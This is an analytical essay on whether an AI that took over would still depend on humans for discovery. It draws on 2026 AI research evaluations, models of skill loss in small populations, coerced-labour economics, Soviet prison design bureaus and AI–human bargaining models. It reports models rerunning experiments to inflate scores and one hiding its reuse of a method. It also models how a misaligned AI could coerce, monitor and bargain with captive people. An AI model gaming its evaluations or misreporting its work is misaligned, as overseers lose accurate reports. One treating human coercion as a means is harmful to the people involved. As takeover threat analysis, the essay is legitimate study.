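All of these methods teach a model things that somebody already knew. In mathematics, AI systems can now also discover things that nobody knew. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are identical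 except for some minus signs. A computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly, using a method in which the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. The proofs establish that no such method exists for the permanent.

In the same month, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was found with AI. For a century and a half, such a proof had been a standard example of a discovery that only a human genius might one day make.

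Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of an argument. An AI with Lean can check its proofs without a mathematician, and it can fail a million times for the price of the electricity. These results are evidence against the view that AIs can only rearrange what people have discovered.

These results don't show that AI could have built up mathematics alone. People asked the question, spent more than forty years on partial results that the models could read, and wrote Lean. They also judged that the question mattered. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the field's most important result of the year so far. Lean would also accept a correct proof of a theorem that no one could care about. A living mathematician might still tell an AI what to prove next, but an AI that has no use for the theorem may not care.

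### When nobody has set the problem precisely

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Three groups tested AI systems on AI research in 2026. Differences in how much of the problem each group had already defined explain why their results appear contradictory.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to match the discovery of SDPO, a training method they had not read about. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, cut them off from the internet and asked for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had to think of the idea, implement it, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

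Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. Epoch lowered the figure to 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models then repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

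Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several discouraging experiments. So the difficulty was in carrying out an idea as well as having one. The test used only one discovery, and Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

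Inflated results like these would also be a problem for a misaligned AI. If it handed research to thousands of copies of itself and they reported noise as progress, it would base its next chip factory on false findings. People caught the exaggeration at Epoch, but an AI without people would need another way to catch it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left even more of the problem undefined. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tables of data meets unfamiliar data. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to cover running the model, graphics chips for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would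 conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them at the first bad result. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A reviewer complained that the other agent had tried a few signals, seen them fail and concluded that no such signal could work. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

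The agents had AI reviewers to consult, and these raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, including the most serious ones, but mixed them in with minor complaints. The agents added caveats to their findings and carried on in the same direction. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers, which would replace human feedback in one of the places where it seems hardest to do without. They can't tell whether theirs was reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about them.

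Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. But a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly every failure.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, got a much better result for AI by setting the problem and the scoring method in advance. Their test has eight tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. A Researcher, either a model or a person, proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI, the Coder, writes and runs the code. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

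The multiplier compares how much computing a Researcher needs to reach a given score with how much the expert needs. If the expert takes 20 hours of computing and a model takes 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match what took the expert 40, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval for that multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Among the best models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

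This bears on how long an AI would need to relearn a trade without teachers. A production line that needs 200 one-day rounds of trials, each depending on the last, would take about 87 days if the same advantage held there, which nobody has shown. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, whereas a chip engineer may wait weeks to learn whether a change worked. In their data, the models' final scores relative to the expert's, regardless of how much computing the models used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The models are reaching the expert's level much sooner, but their lead beyond it is growing more slowly.

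TasteVal and the work of Kirgis and colleagues are compatible, because an agent with a score to improve can tell a promising experiment from a poor one, but an agent that has to decide what counts as an answer tends to accept an inadequate one. Prime Intellect found something similar when it gave agents a research task with quick feedback and no internet access. The stronger models chose and interpreted experiments much better than the others, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. In a harder test, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), agents had 12 hours to devise their own experiments and measures of success on 25 problems, and all five models fell short of the target.

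A test from Carnegie Mellon University bears more directly on whether an AI would miss human society. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the literature of four research fields as it stood in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared the proposals with what people in those fields published in 2026. The models predicted the broad directions fairly well but were much worse at predicting the particular approaches.

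This result, over a gap of only a year, gives some support to Tom Dekan's argument that an AI could not work out in advance what people will discover. But the test measures how well AI predicts human researchers, and a proposal can differ from everything they went on to publish and still be better than all of it. An AI with its own laboratories might manage without their ideas.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That percentage counts a decision about a single experiment the same as a decision to abandon a whole line of research. If people mostly make the larger decisions, they could matter a great deal while making only one decision in twenty, but very few people would be needed to do so.

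The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the analysis, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders can't fully check the findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' research abilities are also getting harder to measure.

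### Hypotheses waiting for a test

Outside computing, AI may produce ideas faster than experiments can test them, because it can propose a hypothesis in seconds while the cells needed to test it still take days or weeks to grow. Testing and checking would then become the bottleneck in research.

AI can make a laboratory's backlog of untested hypotheses grow faster even when the laboratory runs more tests. Suppose a group has ten ideas a month and can test eight. With AI, it has twenty ideas and can test ten, so its backlog grows by ten a month instead of two. Another experienced experimenter would be more useful to this group than before it had AI.

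In the short run, AI may increase the value of people who run experiments. How long this lasts depends on whether experiments are held up by a shortage of manual labour or of judgement. Robots could do the manual work. Judgement, such as telling a real effect from a contaminated sample, could stay scarce for longer, because AI systems have so far shown that they can match human judgement mainly where results come back within hours.

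### People and AI working together

An AI that was better than any person at some kind of work could still gain from a person's help, although in chess it no longer does. Research on other kinds of work had also found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an October 2026 reanalysis that found this conclusion too pessimistic. As the title indicates, earlier research had given too little weight to how much people learn.

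One reason teams do badly is that people count the same evidence twice. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about research at MIT, explains that an AI's advice can make a decision worse when the person doesn't realise that it repeats what they already know. For example, a radiologist might start from even odds, see a shadow on a scan and put the chance of cancer at 70%. An AI then gives the same estimate based on the same shadow. If she treated this as independent evidence, she would raise her estimate to about 84%, but it should stay at 70% because she has learned nothing new.

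A misaligned AI would want to know whether people help it, but such studies mostly test whether AI helps people, which it can do without getting any help from them. If the radiologist gets better by learning from the AI, the team's accuracy rises towards that of the AI alone. For the team to do better than the AI alone, she has to notice something that the AI misses, and the AI, or whoever combines their answers, has to know when to believe her.

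The newest experiment on research work also measures how much AI helps people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to help. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. This comparison can't show how much the people added to the model. TasteVal can't either, because its experts had to design their experiments without AI advice, so it compares people alone with models alone.

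There is better evidence that the strongest models, working alone, still fall short in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employee who corrected their output would presumably improve it. It is much harder to guess whether that would still be true of next year's models, given how quickly TasteVal scores have changed.

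### Where something other than a person can mark the answer

AI has needed the least help from people in fields where its work can be checked automatically, and the need is shrinking fastest there. A program can check a finished mathematical proof, software has tests, games have results, and much research on training AI has a score, although Epoch's models showed how easily one can inflate a score by rerunning the same experiment.

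Chipmaking and other engineering also have checks that don't depend on anybody's opinion. Engineers can test whether a finished chip works and measure how much current it leaks. But each check uses up materials and days or weeks of machine time, so an AI gets far fewer attempts than it does at a proof. Much of medicine is similar, except that the checks also require patients. Finding out whether a drug prevents strokes may take five years and thousands of people.

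Teaching, design, negotiation and most writing have no such check, because success in them is largely a matter of how people respond. Developers need experts' criteria to judge this work, and much of Mercor's business may continue as long as there are customers to satisfy.

Choosing what to investigate is different, because an AI would have to do it even if no humans were alive. The only real test of a choice is whether the work turns out to matter, which can take years to become clear. The agents that chose badly in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had only six days. An AI running the chip industry alone would face such choices constantly. It might have to pick one of three new ways of making transistors, each needing two years of trials. Without human engineers to argue with, it would learn how good its judgement was only after the trials.

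## Whether a small group under compulsion could keep producing knowledge

An AI that wanted human engineers to argue with would not need all of them. It could keep the walled town of 50,000 imagined earlier, or a thousand such towns, and put the people to work. Whether this would be enough depends on what happens to knowledge in a small population and how well people think under threat. Anthropologists have studied how small populations lose skills, and economists have studied forced labour, though neither had AI in mind.

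### How skills fade

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' whole toolkit came to about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. Tasmanians once had better tools. At one site, the ratio of stone to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 3,000 years later, and bone tools disappeared from the record soon after. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that the islanders had become too few to preserve their hardest skills.

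In Henrich's model, each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Copying is imperfect. The typical learner falls short of the teacher by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to pick up. Learners also differ from one another, by an amount that depends on β, so now and then somebody misunderstands the teacher in a useful way and ends up better. The next generation then copies that person. Average skill changes in each generation by

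Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is the loss from bad copying. The second is the gain from choosing the best of *N* people, which grows with *N* because a larger group is more likely to contain an exceptional one. The two cancel out when *N* equals e<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup>, and the skill decays in any smaller group.

A hard skill with α = 8 and β = 1 needs about 1,670 learners to keep from declining. A pool of 4,000 gains 0.87 units of skill per generation, while a pool of 1,000 loses 0.52. Henrich puts the Tasmanian pool at roughly 800 to 1,000, after leaving out children and allowing for the division of work by sex. An easier skill with α = 5 needs only about 83 learners, so the Tasmanians could have kept improving it. Their stone tools did get somewhat finer while their bone tools vanished.

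If the town spread its specialists over a hundred processes, each trade would have about 150 people. By Henrich's formula, a trade that size could keep a skill only if α/β were below about 5.6. With fifteen people, the limit would be 3.3. Because *N* enters through a logarithm, the number of people required rises steeply with difficulty, multiplying by 2.7 for each extra point of α/β. Better teaching that cut α/β from 8 to 6 would therefore lower the number required from 1,670 to about 230.

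### Fishing nets, knots and paper planes

Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes an experiment in which the biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. Each group saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and then tried to keep making them. Groups of eight and sixteen made tools as good as or better than the ones they had seen. By the last round, eight of the fifteen pairs were making only arrowheads, compared with one of the twelve groups of sixteen.

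*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. The experimenters' response, *Derex et al. reply* (2014), estimated that a player alone would have had an 80% chance of ending up with only the arrowhead. If players acted independently, a pair would lose the net 64% of the time, and a group of sixteen less than 3% of the time. The actual results were close to this. So most of a big group's advantage may have been that somebody in it was likely to remember how to make a net, and a recording could serve the same purpose.

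Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, varied the number of teachers instead. They ran chains of ten laboratory "generations" in which each learner had access to either one or five people from the previous generation. Beginners learning an image-editing program improved steadily across generations with five teachers but did not improve with one. In a second experiment, the first generation was trained to tie difficult knots. The skill decayed in both conditions, but faster with one teacher, and in the last generation everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one.

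*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite with paper planes. Over eight generations, 543 students built planes after looking at those of one, two or four predecessors. The distance flown rose by 1.21 metres with one predecessor, barely rose with two, and fell slightly with four. The students had to look at every plane, good or bad, and Fay and colleagues suspect that four were too many to hold in mind. Having more people helps when learners can tell whom to copy and ignore the rest, as in the earlier experiments, where they could go straight to the most successful teacher.

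Henrich's critics doubt that people outside laboratories learn this way. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point to fieldwork in which children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where children copy only a parent, or only the most common behaviour, population size makes no difference. They also reject the Tasmanian story. The only artefacts that Tasmanians certainly stopped making were bone points, which took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. They kept making baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make. Of eight studies that weighed population size against another explanation for complex tools, two found that size mattered.

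Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that learners need to copy the most skilled person only some of the time. If they do so in a fraction *p* of cases and copy their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the formula is multiplied by *p*, which slows the change but leaves the critical number unchanged. They also object that, of the six negative studies, three use the same or very similar data and one contains no test. The rest, in their view, use the census population, while the theory concerns the number of people who learn from one another, including people in neighbouring groups. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, call the field evidence mixed, partly because it is hard to measure who learns from whom.

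This exchange seems to weaken the Tasmanian case more than the mechanism. A town run by an AI would satisfy the disputed assumptions better than any society of hunter-gatherers. An AI could work out who the best practitioner was and send every apprentice to that person. If it kept the town sealed, there would be no neighbours to learn from, so the town's population really would be *N*.

### When the machine keeps the records

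Henrich notes in passing that perfect replication means α and β are both zero. The formula then gives no change, whatever the size of the population. An AI that has learned a skill itself is roughly in this position. Once a model can tune an etching machine, it can run in a million copies, all equally good at it. A large population is then no longer needed for anything the AI can already do.

A film of a technician at work preserves only part of the skill, since much of it is tacit. But even poor records can help a lot. Weavers in Tonga lost a technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition. Henrich and colleagues report that people began to reconstruct it from one tattered museum specimen.

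New knowledge is harder to produce, because in Henrich's model all improvement comes from variation in copying. Suppose an AI keeps an exact record of the best performance so far, teaches every apprentice from it and updates it only when somebody does better. The skill can then never decay. But with α/β = 8, the chance that a given apprentice beats the record is 1 − exp(−e<sup>−8</sup>), or about one in 3,000. A trade that takes four recruits a year would improve about once every 750 years on average, while one that takes 4,000 would improve more than once a year. This calculation leaves out deliberate research and applies Henrich's model to a case he didn't consider, but it shows why a good archive might preserve a craft without advancing it.

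An AI that trained all its captives in the same way, however well, would remove the differences it was keeping them for, and could make it even harder for the group to keep producing knowledge. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models people who learn with the help of AI, assuming that this makes their learning more accurate but less varied. People adopt the AI because each of them benefits individually. When they let it replace their own learning, it can slow the accumulation of culture, and more so in larger populations.

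It could restore some of them by keeping groups apart. Derex and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which people could refine a technology or combine two that had developed separately. Closely connected groups converged on similar solutions and then innovated more slowly than groups with fewer links. In models, too, progress is fastest with moderate contact, which stops skills from dying out without making everybody think alike. A hundred towns exchanging a few visitors a year might therefore discover more than one city of the same total size.

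### Counting researchers

The economist Charles Jones explains more directly why the number of researchers matters. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the number of new ideas each year is δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>φ</sup>, where δ is a constant, *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is the stock of existing ideas. A λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If φ is below 1, past discoveries don't help enough to sustain growth by themselves. In the long run, the stock of ideas then grows at the rate λ*n*/(1 − φ), where *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers. When *n* is zero, discovery continues but the growth rate falls towards zero.

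For example, let λ = 1 and φ = 0, so that every researcher has the same number of ideas each year. A fixed group that doubles the stock of ideas in 20 years needs another 40 years to double it again, and 80 more for the next doubling. Computer chips are a real example. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Jones and three co-authors calculated that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at the same rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

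Suppose the world has nine million researchers and an AI keeps 10,000 of them. With λ = 1, discovery slows by a factor of 900. If duplication lowers λ to 0.5, discovery slows by a factor of 30, because many of the missing researchers would have been finding the same things.

So far, *L* has counted only people, but it should also include AIs that can have ideas, and an AI can increase their number by building chips. These AIs may also have different ideas from people's. People tend to improve on what they have one step at a time, so they may miss anything they can't reach that way. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) suggests that machines could explore further.

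Jones, with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, has also written about the in-between case, in which the tasks that remain hard to automate limit the pace of everything else. An AI in that position would have a reason to keep people, but it would need fewer of them because machines would do the rest of the work. If every hour of human thought supports 99 hours of machine work, 10,000 people can sustain as much research as a million could without machines. Discovery in the example would slow by a factor of 9 rather than 900, which an AI with thousands of years ahead of it might accept.

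So the case for a large human population depends on people having ideas that AIs do not have. If people do, an AI that keeps only a few of them loses some of those ideas, nearly all of which people would have had in the future.

### Effort and care

Suppose the town is big enough. Its people still have to want to think, or the AI has to make them.

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economist Stefano Fenoaltea tried to explain why masters treated slaves so differently in different trades. He distinguished work that mostly needs effort, such as breaking rocks, from work that mostly needs care, such as pruning vines. An overseer can see how many rocks a man has broken and hurt him if there are too few. But a frightened, resentful worker prunes badly, and the damage may not show until the harvest. Pain is therefore an effective incentive for effort but a poor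 one for care. On this account, masters relied on threats in mines and on ordinary rewards, including freedom, for craftsmen and managers.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models how much force an employer will choose to use. The worker can refuse the job and run, which is worth *ū* to her. The employer spends money on "guns", meaning guards, threats or a compliant court, which reduce the value of running to *ū* − *g*. She accepts any contract worth at least that much after subtracting the cost of her effort. If running is worth 10 and the guns take away 6, she will accept a contract worth 4 net of effort.

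The central result of "The Economics of Labor Coercion" is that coercion raises workers' effort. Without threats, an employer has to reward success to make a worker try hard, and the harder the worker tries, the more often she succeeds and has to be paid. Threats let the employer avoid these payments, so they save the most when the worker is trying hardest. Workers with worse alternatives are coerced more and work harder, and more productive employers use more force. Coercion always reduces total welfare, because force costs money and only transfers welfare from the worker to the employer. That loss would not deter an AI that gave no weight to the worker's welfare.

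The model is evidence against the hope that captives would be useless. After a takeover, workers might have nowhere to escape to, so their outside option, *ū*, would be very low, and in the model workers with the lowest *ū* are driven hardest.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the worker's project either succeeds or fails, and the employer sees which. That describes breaking rocks but not a great deal of research, where a year without a discovery may mean that the researcher was lazy or that there was nothing to find. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also let workers choose beforehand which skills to acquire. Because an employer coerces a more productive worker more, workers learn too little of what would make them valuable to their current employer and too much of what would help them elsewhere. They suggest this is why forced labour is common in hard, unskilled work and rare where the job needs skills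 specific to one employer, and they connect it to Fenoaltea's care-intensive trades. A clever apprentice in the AI's town would likewise have good reason to hide their ability, since showing it could bring more coercion.

### The prison design bureaus

The Soviet Union forced some of its best engineers to work in prison design bureaus, which the secret police ran and the inmates called sharashkas. An early one produced the I-5 fighter in 1930, and the police set up many more after the mass arrests of the late 1930s.

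Andrei Tupolev, the Soviet Union's leading aircraft designer, went to prison in October 1937. In a guarded bureau in Moscow, he led the design of the Tu-2, a fast twin-engined bomber that first flew in January 1941. Another prisoner there, Vladimir Petlyakov, designed a high-altitude fighter and then, on orders, turned it into a dive bomber, the Pe-2, within about six weeks. Soviet factories built more than 11,000 of them. Sergei Korolev, later the head of the Soviet space programme, arrived in 1940 from a gold mine in Kolyma that had nearly killed him. He worked on the Tu-2 under Tupolev, and then on rocket engines in another prison bureau in Kazan.

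Nobody can call this mere drudgery. Aircraft design is care-intensive if anything is, and men under long sentences did it well.

The prisoners worked for rewards as well as to avoid pain. They had decent food, warm beds and work they loved, and they could hope for release. Petlyakov went free in 1940 and received a Stalin Prize the next year. Tupolev went free in July 1941, and Korolev in 1944. The prisoners also faced the threat of being sent back to the camps. This fits Fenoaltea rather well, because the police used rewards where they needed careful work. It also fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky, because a man whose alternative is Kolyma will work very hard for very little.

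An aeroplane is also unusually easy for overseers to judge, because a test pilot can find out in an afternoon whether it reaches the required speed. The police chief Lavrenty Beria could tell whether the Tu-2 worked without understanding aerodynamics.

Choosing what to build was harder. Leonid Kerber, a prisoner in the bureau, recalls in his memoir that Beria wanted a huge four-engined dive bomber. Tupolev argued that this was absurd and got his smaller aircraft built first. The state got one of its best bombers of the war because Tupolev was willing to contradict Beria even as his prisoner. Most prisoners would have been more careful, and no record exists of the bad ideas they accepted.

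The bureaus were also far from self-sufficient. Free employees worked beside the prisoners, factories outside the prisons supplied the engines and metal, and the state's aerodynamics institute had the wind tunnels. Above all, the prisoners had learned their trade before their arrest. Tupolev had begun his studies before the revolution and spent nearly two decades building up a design organisation, and Korolev had been his student. The police never showed that a prison could train a designer as good as Tupolev from childhood. After about forty years, an AI with a sealed town would depend on people trained that way.

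Compulsion also did not clearly produce better work than freedom. Free Soviet designers produced excellent aircraft in the same years, and Korolev's greatest achievements, the first satellite and the first human spaceflight, came long after his release. The arrests that filled the sharashkas also led to the deaths of talented people. In January 1938 the police shot both the director and the chief engineer of the institute where Korolev had been building rockets. The system looks more productive than it was because we remember the prisoners who lived to design famous machines.

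### What an AI overseer could check

An AI would supervise captive workers better than Beria's men did. Guards in a sharashka could see that an engineer was at his drawing board but could not tell whether his drawings were useful. An AI could watch every worker all the time, for the price of some cameras and computing, and follow the work as well as a colleague would. It could put the same question to two engineers in separate towns and compare their answers. Where a machine can check the answer, as with a proof or a piece of software, the loyalty of the person who supplied it would hardly matter. This would move some work from Fenoaltea's careful kind towards the kind where force works, so cheap monitoring should make captivity more productive than it has been in the past.

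False knowledge would be harder to catch wherever each check took weeks. Good engineers are often wrong about what will work, so a lie looks like an honest mistake. Suppose there are 1,000 engineers, of whom 50 are saboteurs. Honest engineers give wrong advice 20% of the time, and saboteurs 50%. The AI tests ten pieces of advice from each person and flags anybody who was wrong at least five times. It will flag about 31 saboteurs and miss the other 19. It will also flag about 31 honest engineers, so about half of the people it flags will be honest. More tests would separate the two groups, but the AI would have to wait weeks for each one. And if it punishes everyone it flags, honest engineers will learn to suggest only what is sure to work.

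A saboteur could be even more effective by lying rarely. One false statement about which impurity ruins a batch might delay a factory by a year, and she could tell the truth about everything else.

Silence is even harder to detect, because it leaves nothing to test. Kerber recounts that the police asked Tupolev for a list of the specialists he needed. Tupolev feared that anyone he named would be arrested, so he tried to list only people already in prison. His jailers could check every name on the list but had no way to find out whom he had left off. In Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's novel *In the First Circle*, based on his own time in a sharashka, an engineer completes the design for a speech-encoding device, burns the drawings, and bargains for his freedom with what he remembers. This example is fictional, but an AI would face the same difficulty with anyone who had not yet written down an idea.

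An AI might find out some of what people held back. It could learn to read faces and voices much better than any interrogator, or work out from a person's questions what they must have realised. It could also reward people for coming forward, which can get them to speak in a way that punishment can't. But it could not easily measure how much it was still missing. To do that, it would need to compare their findings with those of a similar group who had the same training and equipment but no reason to hold anything back.

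## What an AI that needs people would have reason to give them

People hold back less when cooperating leaves them better off, so an AI that needed their knowledge might prefer bargaining with them to imprisoning them. The bargain need not be generous. Suppose a technician repairs a machine that earns its owner a million pounds a year. If she is the only person who can repair it, and could easily work elsewhere, she can ask for a large part of the million. If a dozen neighbours could also do the repair, or if she has nowhere else to go, she may get little more than food and rent, even though the owner needs the repair just as much.

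### Mohseni's bargain

Mohseni applies this kind of reasoning to humanity and AI. In the model, all people are one party and all AI systems are the other, and the two divide a single stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share *x* and the AI systems get 1 − *x*. The outcome depends mainly on four quantities.

- The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. At 0 it produces nothing without people, and at 1 it loses nothing.
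- The productive share, *x̄*, is the smallest share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If people get less, the AI's productivity falls to the fraction θ.
- The pre-AI share, *x*<sub>h</sub>, would leave people exactly as well off as they were before AI. It is less than the whole stock, because AI lets people do more with the same resources.
- Each side's fallback is what it gets if the two don't agree. People lose a fraction δ of what they had before AI, and the AI carries on alone.

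Failing to agree need not mean war. The two sides might simply stop cooperating and compete for land and electricity.

People's payoff is 1 − e<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *x* is the share of resources they have and *s* measures how productive those resources are when people use them. The payoff rises steeply with the first resources people get and then levels off. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 0.63.

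### When both sides can gain

Take an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and let κ be what it can produce from the whole stock of resources with human help. Without people it uses everything at reduced productivity and produces κθ. If it gives people a share *x* that is large enough to keep them productive, it works at full productivity with what is left and produces κ(1 − *x*). The deal is worth making only if κ(1 − *x*) is more than κθ, which means that *x* must be less than 1 − θ. People end up better off than before AI only if *x* is more than *x*<sub>h</sub>. A share that meets all these conditions exists only when

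θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*<sub>h</sub>).

Capability, κ, cancels out, so an AI that became a thousand times more capable but needed people just as much would have no more reason to end the exchange. Mohseni assumes that in practice an AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, but it is the greater independence that would end the exchange.

For example, suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so *s* is 10. People then need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before. Suppose also that the productive share is 0.05 and that people lose half of their pre-AI payoff if talks fail. Exchange can benefit both sides as long as the AI's independence is below 0.9. At 0.92, the AI would get 92% of its maximum alone but only 90% if it gave people a tenth of everything, so it would refuse. It would still give them 5%, because it would keep 95%. People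 would then keep working but be worse off than before AI. Above 0.95, the AI would not give them even 5%.

### An AI that drives a hard bargain

The condition shows only that a good deal is possible. To work out which deal the two sides reach, Mohseni uses a standard solution from bargaining theory. With equal bargaining power, they settle on the share that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. Bargaining power represents advantages such as patience and speed, and a side with more of it gets better terms. With the numbers above, people's payoff, which was 0.63 before AI, is as follows:

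| AI's independence | Equal bargaining power | AI has nearly all the power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

In the top row, the AI can produce nothing without people, yet people still end up at 0.39 if it has nearly all the bargaining power. It gives them the productive share of 5% and keeps the rest. Their fallback is worth only 0.32, so it doesn't help them. Even with equal bargaining power, people fall below their old standard of living once the AI's independence passes about 0.81, well before the limit of 0.9.

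Mohseni also tested 16,384 combinations of the model's settings. A mutually beneficial exchange was possible in 62% of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37%, and bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges of settings used, so they are not forecasts. They do suggest that anyone who argues only that the AI needs us leaves out a large part of the problem.

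The gloomy column of the table depends on the assumption that keeping people productive takes less than keeping them as well off as before, which could easily be wrong. If resources became 25 times as productive in human hands, people would need only 4% of them to match their old standard of living, but the AI would still have to hand over 5% to keep them productive. Even an AI with all the bargaining power would then leave them at 0.71, better off than before AI. However, the same technology might also reduce the share needed to keep people productive, since if food takes fewer resources to produce, it takes fewer resources to keep an engineer alive as well as to make her comfortable.

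For knowledge, this depends on how inventive people are when they have only what they need to keep going. If discovery takes well-funded universities, long childhoods and the freedom to waste time, the productive share is high and an AI seeking discoveries has to provide all of it. Prisoners in the Soviet prison bureaus produced good aircraft in return for decent food and a warm bed, but a freer society had already trained them.

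### Replaceable experts

An AI that could get the same help from several groups would have to give far less for it. Suppose two identical teams of engineers can each run an essential etching process, and each would get a payoff of 0.32 without a deal. One team asks for 0.60. The other would rather have 0.59 than 0.32, so it undercuts, and the first team answers with 0.58. The bidding stops only at 0.32, where neither team gains anything by winning. Mohseni proves that this happens however much the AI depends on the process. If the teams' no-deal payoffs differ, say 0.20 and 0.30, the winner gets at most 0.30.

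People get good terms only when the AI cannot get what it needs from another group, either because one group alone has it or because all the groups bargain together. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. They stay better off than before AI until its independence passes 0.92, even if it cares nothing for them. The other 95% need it to care about them substantially when its independence is only 0.5. This is because the calculation assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and loses more if talks fail. With the same power and losses as the elite, the majority would also be safe at 0.5.

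Competition between AIs works in people's favour, but it can't raise offers above what human help is worth. If two AIs each want to be humanity's only partner, they will bid up to that value, 1 − θ. At an independence of θ = 0.93, that is 7% of the resources, less than the 10% people need in the example.

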